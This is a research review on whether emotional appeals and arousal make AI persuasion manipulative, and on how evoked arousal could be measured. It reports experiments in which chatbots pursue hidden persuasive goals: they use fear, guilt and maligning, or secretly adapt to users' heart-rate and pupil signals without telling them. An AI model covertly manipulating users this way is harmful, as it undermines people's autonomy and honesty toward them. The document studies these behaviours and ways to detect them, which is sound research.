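In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) started with 250 pairs of arguments in English or German, 50 from each of five collections. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of an issue, but one was emotional and the other plain. OpenAI's GPT-4o toned down the emotional argument and made the plain one more emotional. Combining the originals and the rewrites gave four versions of each pair, or 1,000 pairs. Five people judged each pair, saying which argument they found more convincing or that the two were equal.

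In about 54 to 62% of cases, depending on the collection, the change in emotion left the ranking as it was. When the ranking did change, the direction varied:

- In parliamentary debates, emotion made an argument more convincing more often than less convincing, by an average of 8 percentage points.
- In arguments from an online portal, it helped and hurt about equally often, at around 18% each.
- In a set of German arguments about health, law, finance and politics, it helped in 14% of cases and hurt in 30%.

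With the five collections weighted equally, emotion helped only about 2 percentage points more often than it hurt. Some of the changes in ranking are probably noise, since people who rank similar arguments twice don't always give the same answer. Chen and Eger had no repeat rankings of unchanged pairs, which would have shown how common this was. But a ranking can also hide small effects, because an argument may become more convincing without overtaking its rival.

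In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) studied only fallacious arguments. They took 200 short examples of five fallacies, such as attacking the person instead of the argument or assuming that a popular belief must be true. Four language models then produced 800 emotional versions by adding a personal story, a vivid image or loaded words. Three people read each of the 1,000 arguments, named the fallacy if they saw one, chose the emotion they felt most strongly and rated how convincing the argument was.

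Readers were worse at naming the fallacies in the emotional versions of the arguments than in the originals. Their F1 score dropped by 14.5%, from 0.563 to about 0.48. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when readers miss a fallacy and when they choose the wrong one. The share of arguments that readers labelled as fallacious also fell, from about 91% to 86%. But the emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing.

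Emotion may not explain all of the loss of accuracy. Some readers may have given the "wrong" answer because the rewrite had changed the fallacy. In an earlier check, the models had preserved the original fallacy in only 89% of their rewrites. Chen and colleagues then dropped the least reliable models and one of the rewriting methods, so the main study probably had fewer such errors. One rewrite turned people who "don't like" K-pop into people who "hate" it, which is a different claim as well as a more emotional one.

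Readers in the study also saw no sound arguments. Those who called fewer emotional arguments fallacious may have been reasoning less well, or they may just have become more lenient. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether emotional wording also made readers less likely to call sound arguments fallacious.

### How both results can be true

The two studies measured different things. Spotting a fallacy means recognising a particular flaw, while how convincing readers find an argument also depends on what they already believe and whether the conclusion seems plausible. Someone may be unable to explain what is wrong with "everyone is buying ferrets, so they must make good pets" and still doubt the conclusion.

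The numbers from the fallacy study are consistent with this:

1. Emotional wording raised the share of arguments in which readers saw no fallacy from about 9% to 14%, an increase of 5 percentage points.
2. Readers who saw no fallacy rated the argument about one standard deviation more convincing than readers who saw one.
3. If missing the fallacy accounts for that whole difference, convincingness should rise by about 0.05 × 1, or 0.05 standard deviations, which is close to the 0.04 that the researchers found.

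Readers also found the arguments generally unconvincing. The average rating was 1.67 out of 5, and 59% of ratings were "not convincing at all". Emotional wording might matter more in arguments that readers already find plausible.

Loaded words and personal stories reduced accuracy in naming fallacies by about the same amount. But compared with the original arguments, those with loaded words were slightly less convincing and those with personal stories were slightly more convincing. A fall in fallacy detection is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a message will be.

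Neither study measured arousal. Chen and Eger asked which argument evoked stronger emotions, which measures intensity. The fallacy study recorded which emotion people felt, so its results can at least be compared with how arousing those emotions usually are.

| Emotion the reader felt | Usual arousal | F1 for naming the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Varies | 0.528 |
| Anger | High | 0.501 |
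| Surprise | High | 0.464 |
| Disgust | Varies | 0.461 |
| None | Not applicable | 0.437 |
| Sadness | Low | 0.337 |
| Fear | High | 0.283 |

Arousal does not explain this order. Fear and anger are both high in arousal, but frightened readers did worst and angry readers did second best. Sad readers did almost as badly as frightened ones, although sadness is low in arousal. Readers also found arguments more convincing when they felt fear, sadness or enjoyment, and less convincing when they felt anger or disgust.

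Only fear differed significantly from no emotion (p = 0.023), and that result would not remain significant after a strict correction for six comparisons. Causation could also run in the opposite direction, because a reader who misses the flaw in an argument that some food causes cancer has more reason to be afraid than one who notices it.

Readers reported no emotion in almost half of their judgments. In the earlier check of the rewrites, people identified a different emotion from the intended one in 74% of cases. Both figures support the earlier point that a text's wording is a poor predictor of what a particular reader feels.

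### Arousing words and changed minds on Reddit

The Reddit forum ChangeMyView offers better evidence of whether people change their minds than convincingness ratings do. People post an opinion there, invite others to challenge it and publicly mark any reply that changes their view. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful reply to the same post, then asked eight language models to judge whether each reply would change the poster's view.

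Arousal appears in an appendix table of 40 features, not among the nine features of the posts and replies in the main analysis. It predicted neither the human outcomes (p = 0.430, or 0.671 after correction for the number of tests) nor the models' judgments (p = 0.990, or 0.994 after correction). Calmer replies were estimated to be slightly more successful with people, but this result was well within the range of chance.

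This result is only limited evidence against an effect of arousal, because none of the 40 features significantly predicted the human outcomes after the correction. Even the number of words did not, although the length of the reply was the strongest predictor in the main analysis. Many of the features overlap, such as the number of words, sentences and paragraphs, so their separate effects are hard to isolate. The table also gives no effect size for arousal, so a small effect remains possible. The score is only a prediction of arousal, since nobody recorded what the posters felt as they read.

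Emotional appeals in general did no better. A language model labelled each reply by whether it appealed to reason, emotion or credibility. Only about 60 of the 6,032 replies relied on emotion alone, and 42% of those succeeded, compared with 50% of all replies. The pairing of replies fixed that overall rate. With so few emotion-only replies, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 54%. Replies that combined all three appeals succeeded 57% of the time, but they may also have been longer.

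Longer replies were more likely to change people's minds, with an odds ratio of 1.46 in the main analysis. So were replies that linked to outside sources (1.16) and replies that introduced material not in the original post (1.15). ChangeMyView attracts people who have volunteered to hear opposing arguments, so they may respond more to information and less to emotion than most chatbot users. Even so, many of them changed their minds, and the arousal of the words in a reply did not help predict whether it would persuade them.

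## How can the arousal an output evokes be measured?

Evaluators have to measure readers' reactions to know how much arousal an output evokes, and even those reactions are hard to interpret. Lexicons and language models can estimate arousal from text alone with little effort, but in a recent two-week trial their estimates were only weakly related to what people said they felt. Asking people directly gives a better measure, and sensors can detect bodily changes that people don't report. However, sensors also respond to light, movement and mental effort, so an evaluator needs a baseline and a neutral text for comparison.

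### How a lexicon gets its scores

The simplest way to score a text is to look up its words in a lexicon. One of the largest, the National Research Council Canada's NRC VAD Lexicon, scores words for valence, arousal and dominance (how powerful or in control something seems). Its second version covers about 55,000 English words and phrases (Mohammad, 2025, *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*).

About 20,000 of these come from the first version, *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018). Annotators saw four words at a time and chose the ones they associated most and least with arousal. A word's score was the proportion of times they chose it as the most arousing minus the proportion of times they chose it as the least, rescaled from 0 to 1. "Abduction" had the highest score, at 0.990, and "napping" was near the lowest, at 0.046.

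About eight annotators rated each of the 25,000 words and 10,000 phrases new to version 2. They rated each item on its own, from −3 for very calm or inactive to 3 for very active. Mohammad dropped anyone who scored below 80% on questions with known answers, averaged the remaining ratings and rescaled the averages to run from −1 to 1.

The averages are very reliable. When Mohammad repeatedly split the ratings into random halves, the two sets of arousal scores correlated at 0.98, so a second group of similar annotators would probably produce almost the same lexicon. But this doesn't show that the words arouse anyone, because annotators were asked about a word's "association with activeness or arousal", with "exercise" and "murderer" given as examples of active words. A person can associate exercise with activity and still feel calm when reading the word.

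Raters for an older lexicon, the Warriner norms, instead judged words by how the words made them feel. About 20 people rated each of 13,915 words, according to Socius' *Norms of Valence, Arousal and Dominance (NoVAD)*, a guide for people who use the lexicon in software. For the words in both lexicons, Mohammad found a correlation of 0.81 for valence but only 0.62 for arousal. Noise in the Warriner ratings explains some of that gap, but correcting for it raises the arousal correlation only to between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on how the published reliabilities are interpreted, which is still lower than for valence. Some of the remaining gap may come from the difference between rating a word as "active" and rating it as "makes me feel excited".

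The Warriner raters also agreed less about exciting words than about calm ones, so the scores are less certain for the words that matter most for detecting manipulation.

### Scoring two chatbot replies

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about two films. It describes the first with "It has an abduction, an exorcism and a homicide" and the second with "It is mellow: a siesta and then more napping." A simple program skips common words such as "it" and "has", looks up the rest and averages their scores. With values from the first version of the lexicon, the calculations are:

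- first reply: (0.990 + 0.980 + 0.973) / 3 = 0.98
- second reply: (0.069 + 0.046 + 0.046) / 3 = 0.05

On version 2's scale, these would be about 0.96 and −0.89. The ranking makes sense, since most people would expect the first film to be more exciting.

Suppose a parent asks whether the first film is suitable for a seven-year-old, and the chatbot replies, "It has no abduction, no exorcism and no homicide." The program also gives this reassuring answer 0.98, because it skips the word "no". Reversing the score after "no" would not solve the problem, because although "not good" roughly means "bad", a film with no homicide is not necessarily very calm.

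Context can cause the opposite error. If an airline passenger asks what the pilot was doing when the plane suddenly lost height, the reply "He was napping" would alarm most passengers, but it scores 0.05 because its words are among the calmest in the lexicon.

Even the averaging involves a choice. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024), which scored posts on Twitter and Weibo, divided by the total number of words in each post:

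arousal of a post = sum of (times a word appears × its arousal score) / number of words in the post

Both film descriptions have nine words, so this formula would reduce the first score from 0.98 to 0.33 and the second from 0.05 to 0.02. In effect, it gives every unscored word an arousal of zero, the lowest value on that scale. A wordy reply would therefore score lower than a short one with the same content.

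Version 2 scores some phrases as single units, which helps with phrases such as "on edge", which is highly arousing although neither of its words is. *Breaking Bad* (Mohammad, 2025), a companion paper about phrases, found that two-word phrases tended to score higher when their words did, but this trend was markedly weaker for arousal than for valence. Many phrases with high or low arousal consisted entirely of neutral words.

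Mohammad warns users not to draw conclusions about a single sentence from the scores of its words. The lexicon works better for comparing large collections of text, where individual errors tend to average out. An evaluator could use it to check whether one model's replies contain more arousing words than another's across thousands of conversations, but not to judge a particular reply.

### Trained predictors and expressed arousal

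A trained predictor learns from texts that people have rated. Because it processes whole sentences, it can learn that "no homicide" differs from "a homicide". In *Don't Get Too Excited*, Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) told 12 openly available language models to play characters in particular emotional states, such as very unpleasant and very excited. They then scored the resulting text with a predictor trained on 34 collections of rated text in 13 languages.

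The scores matched the instructions better for valence than for arousal. Llama 3, one of the best performers, reached correlations of 0.75 for valence and 0.59 for arousal when the researchers gave it examples to imitate. Mistral reached 0.84 and 0.37. The models also tended to sound calmer than the researchers had asked them to. But these results can't show whether the models failed to express arousal or the predictor failed to detect it, because the predictor was the only measure of arousal.

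The arousal an output expresses, even if measured perfectly, could differ from the arousal it evokes in the reader. Fazzi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people talked to virtual humans designed to evoke particular emotional states. The virtual humans changed people's valence. People could recognise how aroused the virtual humans were meant to be, but did not become aroused themselves.

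### Comparing a model's estimates with people's own reports

Asking a general-purpose language model to estimate arousal requires no special training. In *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models* (2023), a model's ratings of 151 emotion words correlated with human ratings at 0.89 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. That model is now old, and rating single words is much easier than estimating what a particular person feels.

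Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, tested the harder task with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. For 14 days, 19 American adults told a supportive chatbot about events in their lives, such as problems at work. They rated their feelings on nine-point scales before and after each conversation. Claude estimated the same ratings from the text without seeing the person's answers for that session, though it had other information, including a description of the person and a summary of earlier sessions. Across 1,093 sessions, its initial estimates correlated with people's own ratings at 0.681 for valence, 0.538 for dominance and 0.236 for arousal.

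A correlation of 0.236 means the estimates accounted for less than 6% of the variation in reported arousal (0.236² ≈ 0.056), compared with about 46% for valence. Simplifying the task to a choice between low and high arousal barely helped. The NRC VAD lexicon did even worse, with a correlation of 0.016.

These figures describe how well a model can infer a person's feelings from that person's own account. An evaluator of manipulation instead needs to predict how a person will react to the model's words. Claude's estimates after each conversation come closer to this, because Claude had the full transcript, including the chatbot's replies. For arousal, those estimates correlated with people's ratings at only 0.175.

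The model also got the average direction of change wrong. People reported that their arousal rose by 0.334 points on average from before to after the conversation. The model's estimates were 0.129 points too low beforehand and 1.097 points too low afterwards. The change it predicted was therefore:

0.334 − (1.097 − 0.129) = −0.634

The model estimated that the conversations calmed people by about 0.6 points, but people said they had become slightly more activated. The model may have rated the conversations as calming because they were supportive. But some people started out tired or dejected, and feeling better gave them more energy.

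### Why arousal is harder to predict than valence

The gap between valence and arousal appears in nearly every comparison:

| Comparison | Correlation for valence | Correlation for arousal |
|---|---|---|
| First NRC VAD lexicon and Warriner norms | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Language model and people, 151 emotion words | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Claude and self-report, before the conversation | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Claude and self-report, after the conversation | 0.61 | 0.18 |
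| NRC VAD lexicon and self-report | 0.32 | 0.02 |

One reason is that people disagree more about arousal than about valence, so a predictor has a less consistent target to learn. When annotators rated Hebrew text for *Unveiling Affective Polarization Trends in Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025), the average correlation between two annotators was 0.87 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Even a predictor that perfectly matched the average arousal rating of very many annotators would correlate with any one of them at about 0.82 (the square root of 0.67). That limit is still far above the 0.24 in the chatbot trial.

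Some of the disagreement may come from raters who confuse arousal with intensity. *Emosaic* (2020), a tool that turns the emotions in a text into colours, even defines arousal as the intensity of an emotion.

Text also lacks many of the cues that reveal arousal in person, such as a fast or trembling voice. In the chatbot trial, participants could speak instead of typing, but the system converted their speech to text before Claude made its estimates. Eight of the 19 participants said that Claude had misjudged the strength of their feelings. One distinguished between venting and actually being angry, which can look the same in text. Claude might have done better with the audio, but there is no audio to analyse when someone reads a reply in silence.

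### Arousal directions inside language models

Researchers can also look for arousal in a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. They can compare the activations for calm and excited passages to find a direction, which is a consistent difference between the two. They can then measure how far the activations for any new passage lie along that direction. Adding the direction to the activations while the model is writing can make its text sound more agitated.

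Such a direction describes how the model represents the text, or the character it is playing. It could help developers detect when a model is about to write something agitated, but it doesn't measure the reader's arousal. The sentence about biopsy results would produce the same activations whether the patient or the receptionist was reading it. If the conversation revealed who was reading, the activations might reflect that, but they would still only predict the reader's arousal.

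### Asking readers how they feel

The most direct way to measure evoked arousal is to ask people to rate their own. The Self-Assessment Manikin (SAM) has them do this with simple drawings of a figure, with one row for each dimension of emotion. In the arousal row, the figure ranges from calm and sleepy to visibly agitated. The drawings reduce the need to explain what "arousal" means and make the scale easier to use in different languages.

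Self-report has several weaknesses. People may guess what the researcher hopes to find, or may not notice that a message has affected them. They also use scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. Asking during a conversation interrupts it, but asking at the end of a long one makes people combine several feelings into one number. Someone alarmed by the second reply and reassured by the tenth might choose the middle of the scale.

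Asking people to rate their arousal both before and after they read a text accounts for stable differences between them, but not for chance variation in their ratings. In the chatbot trial, arousal fell by an average of 0.55 points in sessions that people began feeling anxious and rose by an average of 0.78 points in sessions they began feeling dejected. The chatbot may have calmed anxious people and energised dejected ones, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot had no effect. Quan and colleagues grouped the sessions by the first rating. People who happen to give an unusually high first rating tend to give a lower one next time, and vice versa.

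Researchers can solve this problem by comparing people who read the output with people who read a neutral text, because chance affects both groups equally. The neutral text should match the output in length, topic and difficulty, so that the main remaining difference is the wording under test.

### Skin, heart and pupils

Bodily signals don't depend on what people are willing or able to report, and sensors can record them throughout a conversation. But all of these signals also respond to things other than emotion.

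| Signal | What the sensor records | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | How easily a weak current passes through the skin, which increases with sweat | Heat, movement, deep breaths, mental effort |
| Heart rate | Heartbeats per minute | Movement, speaking, breathing, temperature, mental effort |
| Pupil size | Diameter of the pupil | Light, mental effort, the distance at which the eyes focus |

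Skin conductance has the clearest link with arousal, because the sympathetic nervous system controls the sweat glands. In *Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds*, Brouwer, van Wouwe and colleagues (2013) showed 11 people two-minute series of pictures, sounds or both. The arousing series included an aimed gun and sky divers. Skin conductance was higher during the more arousing series, whether pleasant or unpleasant, and the difference grew over the two minutes. The sample was small, but many earlier studies had found the same link.

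Heart rate is harder to interpret. In the same experiment, it was lower during the arousing series than during the calmer ones. In earlier studies, people's hearts tended to speed up when they recalled emotional memories but sometimes slowed down when they looked at arousing pictures. A reader who pictures a frightening scene may be doing a bit of both, so it is unclear whether their heart should speed up or slow down.

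Brouwer and colleagues also measured heart rate variability, or how much the time between heartbeats varies. It increased with arousal in their experiment, but other studies have linked fear and work stress to lower variability. Before using either measure, an evaluator would need to establish whether arousal should raise or lower it for the kind of text they are testing.

Pupils widen with arousal, but also when people do mental arithmetic or struggle with a difficult sentence. A careful argument could therefore widen a reader's pupils by making the reader think, which is the opposite of what a marker of manipulation should detect. Light has an even larger effect, so showing one reply on a white background and another on a dark one could easily change pupil size more than the wording does. Different signals can also give conflicting results for the same experience, as skin conductance and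 pupil size did in the Japanese experiment on awe.

The same experiment by Brouwer and colleagues gives another reason to measure readers' arousal instead of relying on other people's ratings. Earlier raters had given the unpleasant, arousing sounds, such as sirens and plane crashes, an average arousal of 6.80 out of 9, but the 11 participants gave them only 5.40. Ratings of a chatbot's replies could differ between groups in the same way.

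Suppose, for example, that a person's heart rate is 70 beats per minute at rest and averages 76 as they read and answer a guilt-inducing reply. On another occasion, it rises from 70 to 74 with a neutral reply of similar length and difficulty. Reading and answering would then account for 4 of the 6 extra beats, so the guilt-inducing wording would account for at most:

(76 − 70) − (74 − 70) = 2 beats per minute

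One person's heart rate can easily vary that much by chance, so the evaluator would need many people or many repetitions. Skin conductance takes a second or more to respond and longer to recover, so a rise is hard to match to a particular sentence in a long reply.

One reasonable design is to randomly assign people to read either the output or a plain version with the same facts, ask them to rate their arousal before and after reading, and record their skin conductance throughout. If both measures rose more in people who read the output, the evaluator could be fairly confident that its wording was arousing, but would still not know whether it was manipulative.

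### Using bodily signals to persuade

The signals that might help an evaluator detect manipulation can also help a chatbot persuade. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this using a virtual-reality headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and cameras that measure the pupils. Twenty-four people aged 18 to 40 each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model first released in 2023. They chose topics they had a clear opinion on, such as AI ethics or the cost of living, and the chatbot argued the opposite side for six to eight minutes.

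In two of the four conversations, the researchers gave the chatbot data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, along with their resting averages. They also told it to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two conversations, it received neither the data nor these instructions. Participants wore the same headset throughout and did not know that their signals were being used until halfway through the session. Each half included one conversation of each kind.

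Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). After the researchers told them, the difference shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant.

People can call an argument persuasive without changing their minds, so Wei and colleagues also compared opinions before and after each conversation. Across both halves of the session, opinions shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale in conversations with sensing (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved at least one point towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%), an odds ratio of 3.2. This comparison excludes three conversations in which the participant began with a neutral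 opinion and so had no opposite side to move towards.

Disclosure did not clearly reduce this effect on opinions, though the study was too small to rule out a reduction. Persuasiveness ratings fell after the disclosure, but it always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot might also have contributed.

Sensing had no statistically significant effect on self-reported arousal, which participants rated with the SAM after each conversation. They reported slightly more negative emotion with sensing, but that result was borderline (p = 0.050). An evaluator who relied on the arousal ratings would have had no sign that one version of the chatbot was more persuasive. However, with 24 people and one rating per conversation, the study could easily have missed a small or brief rise in arousal. It gave the chatbot heart rate and pupil size data but did not use them to measure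 how much each version aroused people.

It is also unclear whether the bodily signals themselves made the chatbot more persuasive. The version with sensing had extra instructions about tone, and it behaved differently in ways not obviously connected to heart rate. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without sensing, and its conversations were slightly shorter. Perhaps participants found confident statements more persuasive than a series of questions.

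A preliminary test suggests that the data did affect the replies. Judges detected the chatbot adapting to the person's emotions in 99.6% of cases when it had both the data and an instruction to use them, but in only 15.1% when it had the instruction alone. This doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. To test whether accuracy matters, researchers could keep the instructions the same and secretly give the chatbot another person's data in half of the conversations. If the chatbot were just as persuasive with the wrong person's data, the benefit would come from the change in style.

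The signals were ambiguous. Each measurement ran from when the chatbot's message appeared until the participant submitted a spoken reply, so it included listening, thinking and talking. A flashing red light also reminded participants of a 50-second time limit, which could have affected their pupils and their stress. Wei and colleagues therefore describe the data as ambiguous context, not as measurements of emotion.

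The study also had a small university sample, used different topics in each condition, relied on one old model and measured opinions only immediately after each conversation. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain. But the study shows that a commercial headset can collect these signals during a persuasive conversation and pass them to a chatbot without the user noticing.

### EU rules on emotion recognition

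The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which includes data about their bodies and behaviour. This definition would probably cover a chatbot that inferred excitement from a user's heart rate, but it would not cover a lexicon that scored the chatbot's own replies, because the lexicon uses no data about the user's body.

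Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, it allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, and it requires organisations that use it to inform the people exposed to it. Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are exempt, so studies of evoked arousal can still use them.

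A company that secretly used heart-rate data in this way would therefore probably break the duty to inform. But informing users may not be enough for them to recognise the influence. One participant in the headset study said that even after learning about the sensors, they "couldn't really tell" what the chatbot was doing with the signals.

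## Do emotional tactics by AI systems change what people believe or do?

Emotional tactics can change what people do, at least briefly, but there is little evidence that they help AI systems change opinions. In an experiment modelled on apps that offer an artificial friend or partner, people who had said goodbye stayed up to 80 seconds longer on average when the chatbot sent a manipulative reply instead of a plain farewell. In Google DeepMind's experiments on public policy, telling a model to use tactics such as fear and guilt more than tripled how often it used them, but did not clearly make it more persuasive. Neither team measured how emotionally aroused people were, so their results are only about manipulative cues in the text.

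### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. The 10,101 participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported police use of live facial recognition. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- Explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal, such as turning the person against the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
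- Non-explicit steering: the model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues, and the researchers told it not to deceive or to invent misinformation.
- Information cards: participants had no contact with the model and turned over cards that favoured one side.

Conversations with the model lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again and made two choices they believed had real consequences. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a fictitious campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a bonus on their decision. In the health experiments, they chose between two fictitious supplements and could trade their bonus for a trial supply.

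Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if someone who started neutral or on the model's side moved at least half of the remaining distance to full agreement, for example from 60 to 80. They counted it as flipped if someone started on the opposite side and crossed the midpoint. These measures are coarse, since a move from 48 to 52 counts as a flip but a move from 10 to 45 counts as no change.

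### Counting the cues

The researchers chose eight cues after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics.

| Cue | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a real danger or invents one |
| Appeal to guilt | Makes the person feel that they have done wrong, or would do wrong by not acting |
| Othering and maligning | Gives another group bad qualities or blames it unfairly |
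| Doubt about surroundings | Undermines trust in the people around the person, or in institutions such as the news media |
| Doubt about perception | Makes the person question their own memory, abilities or point of view |
| False promises | Offers a reward that is very unlikely to arrive |
| Social conformity pressure | Pushes the person to follow a group's norms |
| False urgency or scarcity | Stresses a deadline or a shortage to force a decision |

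Some of the eight cues involve emotions such as fear and guilt, but others, such as false promises and doubt about the news, could leave a reader calm. A count of all eight therefore includes more than emotional appeals.

A second language model, the judge, marked the cues in every reply from the policy conversations. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear-cut examples that experts had labelled. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human labels only 57.3% of the time, and people confirmed about 70% of the cues it reported.

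People also disagreed with one another about the hard cases. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, experts and the judge scored 0.15, and experts and laypeople scored −0.05. Whether a borderline reply counts as fearmongering evidently depends a lot on who is reading it. The hard set contained no obvious negatives, so it understates how accurate the judge is on ordinary replies.

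The judge found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common. In conversations with simulated users, the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%. When the researchers told the model simply to help the simulated user decide, the rate was 1.9%. Giving the model something to argue for was apparently enough to produce some cues, even without asking for them.

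### More cues but similar outcomes

The table gives the percentage of participants who showed each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two steering conditions.

| Subject | Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| | Belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
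| | Signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| | Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 49%* | 42% | 17% |
| | Belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| | Staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 59%* | 50% | 58% |
| | Belief flipped | 55%* | 41% | 46% |
| | Asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| | Bought trial supply | 11% | 10% | 10% |

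The steering conditions differed significantly in only three of the 12 comparisons, none of them in public policy, the only subject in which the researchers counted cues. The cues may still have had an effect. Explicit steering flipped policy opinions about 3 or 4 percentage points more often, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −3 to 10 points, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

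In health, the difference may have arisen mainly because the explicit instructions gave the model more to say, rather than because of the cues. Participants in that subject rated the model's knowledge at 2.78 out of 5 under non-explicit steering and 3.32 under explicit steering, compared with more than 4 in the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards on health topics made the model less engaging. Under non-explicit steering, the model strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

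The gap between the model and the cards is larger, but it is not evidence of manipulation, because a chatbot, unlike the cards, can answer questions and respond to objections. On public policy, the model under non-explicit steering used cues in fewer than one in ten replies and still changed people's opinions 14 percentage points more often than the cards did. Most of its persuasive advantage must therefore have come from something other than the cues.

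Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, participants in India were more likely to sign, donate or buy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A change in belief therefore doesn't reliably predict whether people will act.

### Do fear and guilt backfire?

Akbulut and colleagues also found that in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action the model promoted. They were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model maligned others or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are the corrected results, published after the researchers found an error in how they had filtered the data.

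These correlations are weak evidence that fear and guilt backfire. One reason is the number of tests. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, though the researchers left out cues that were too rare. If no cue had any effect, about 1.6 of 32 correlations would still reach the 5% level by chance, and the researchers did not correct for this.

A correlation can also be statistically significant but very small. With roughly 2,400 policy conversations, a correlation of 0.04 between a cue and signing the petition is enough to be significant, but it would account for less than 0.2% of the variation in signing.

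The most serious problem is that the model chose when to use each cue, so it may have tried fear on people who were already resisting. Suppose it talks to 100 receptive people and 100 resistant ones, and that 60% of the receptive people and 20% of the resistant ones change their minds whatever it does. If it tries fear on 20 of the receptive people and 60 of the resistant ones, 30% of those 80 people change their minds, compared with about 47% of the other 120, even though fear had no effect.

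- With fear, 12 receptive and 12 resistant people change their minds, which is 24 of 80, or 30%.
- Without fear, 48 receptive and 8 resistant people change their minds, which is 56 of 120, or 47%.

In this example, fear has no effect on anyone, but it appears to backfire. Longer conversations could create the same false impression, because a person who keeps arguing gives the model more chances to use a cue.

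The positive correlations have similar weaknesses. Maligning is easier on some policies than others. An argument about tax breaks for private schools can easily blame a wealthy minority, but it is harder to find someone to blame in an argument about high-speed rail. If opinions on those tax breaks are also easier to change, maligning will correlate with persuasion even if it doesn't cause it.

Comparing the steering conditions avoids these problems because the researchers randomly assigned people to conditions, but it tests all the cues together. If fear actually made the AI less persuasive and maligning made it more persuasive, the two effects could cancel out and produce the similar outcomes in the table. A better experiment would randomly assign one cue to each conversation and compare it with a version that gives the same facts without the cue.

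The apparent failure of fear also seems inconsistent with other evidence. Fear appeals in health campaigns persuade people on average, and in the study of fallacies by Chen and colleagues, readers who felt afraid found arguments more convincing. One explanation is that the judge counted attempts to frighten people, whether or not they worked. Someone who thinks a warning is exaggerated may feel no fear and trust the model less.

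Akbulut and colleagues could have checked this by asking participants how they felt, but their questionnaire covered other things, such as whether the chatbot was knowledgeable, repetitive or enjoyable. In the policy experiments, people enjoyed the conversations about equally under both kinds of steering (4.09 and 4.08 out of 5), but they found the explicitly steered model slightly less balanced (3.50 against 3.70), so some may have noticed that it was pushing them.

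### Detecting tactics and predicting belief change

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found a similar gap between manipulative language and its effects. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions the assistant had a hidden harmful goal, such as getting the person to share more data, and in others its hidden goal was to help.

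The researchers then scored the conversations with existing methods for detecting manipulation, deception and persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with how far people's beliefs moved, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. Asking a language model directly how much the person's belief would change worked much better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Part of that success may have come from having the person's starting belief, since someone who starts at 95 out of 100 has little room to move up.

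In this comparison, Shen and colleagues measured the size of each change and ignored its direction, so a person the manipulation repelled counted the same as one it persuaded. A useful detector of influence should still have picked up some change. Their results support Akbulut and colleagues' conclusion that developers need to measure propensity and efficacy separately.

Exposing the tactics seems to weaken their influence. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave 488 people advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. They compared an ordinary chat window with one that labelled manipulative messages, highlighted the relevant words and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. Participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal in the labelled version.

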